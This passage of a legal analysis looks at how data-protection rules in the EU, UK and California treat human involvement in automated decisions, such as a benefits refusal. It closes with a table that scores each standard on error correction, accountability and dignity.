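The draft does require the office to explain which factors led to the decision in her case. But its list of what a reviewer should do omits answering her statement. A reviewer could consider the loan, find that she was still €60 over the limit and reply only that the refusal stands. That would satisfy the first two parts of the attention test but not the third.

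Involving a human from the start can also remove some of a person's protections. If the caseworker has authority and training and checks the data before the letter goes out, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22C does not apply. Marta then has no right under that article to make representations, even though the caseworker may never have looked at her statement. The office avoids the duties that do most for dignity by meeting a test that mostly concerns authority and competence. The same can happen under Article 22 of the GDPR and in California, though it is somewhat less likely there because the duty to consider relevant information is broader.

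Other laws may fill the gap. Administrative law often gives people a hearing before an authority acts against them, and many countries let claimants appeal to a tribunal. But data protection law could address the problem directly by counting human involvement only if the reviewer considers what the person has said. It would be simpler to keep the right to make representations for every significant decision in which a computer system plays a large part, whether or not a human was involved.

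The following table compares the standards as they stood in December 2026.

| Standard | Status | Error correction | Accountability | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(1), with guidelines | In force | Partly: a competent reviewer considers the data, but nobody has to measure the result | Partly: the organisation must prove real involvement, but need not name a reviewer | Weakly: no duty to hear the person |
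| GDPR, Article 22(3) | In force for decisions based on contract or consent | Only where someone complains | Partly: the person can contest the decision | Partly: the person can state their view, usually afterwards |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems | The main aim, but with no required reduction in errors | Partly: competence and authority, but no body to question the overseer | Weakly: covers fundamental rights, but includes no hearing |
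| UK, Article 22A, with ICO guidance | Law in force, guidance in draft | Partly: training and review of every decision | Partly: authority and a record of the review | Weakly: the reviewer may consider only the system's data |
| UK, Article 22C, with ICO guidance | Law in force, guidance in draft | Only where someone complains | Partly: an explanation and a way to contest | Mostly: a reviewer considers what the person says, but only on request and afterwards |
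| California, human involvement | From 1 January 2027 | Partly: the reviewer must analyse all relevant information | Partly: authority, but no body to question the reviewer | Partly: covers statements already on file |
| California, human appeal | From 1 January 2027 | Only where someone appeals | Partly: the reviewer can overturn the decision | Mostly: the reviewer considers what the person submits, but only afterwards |
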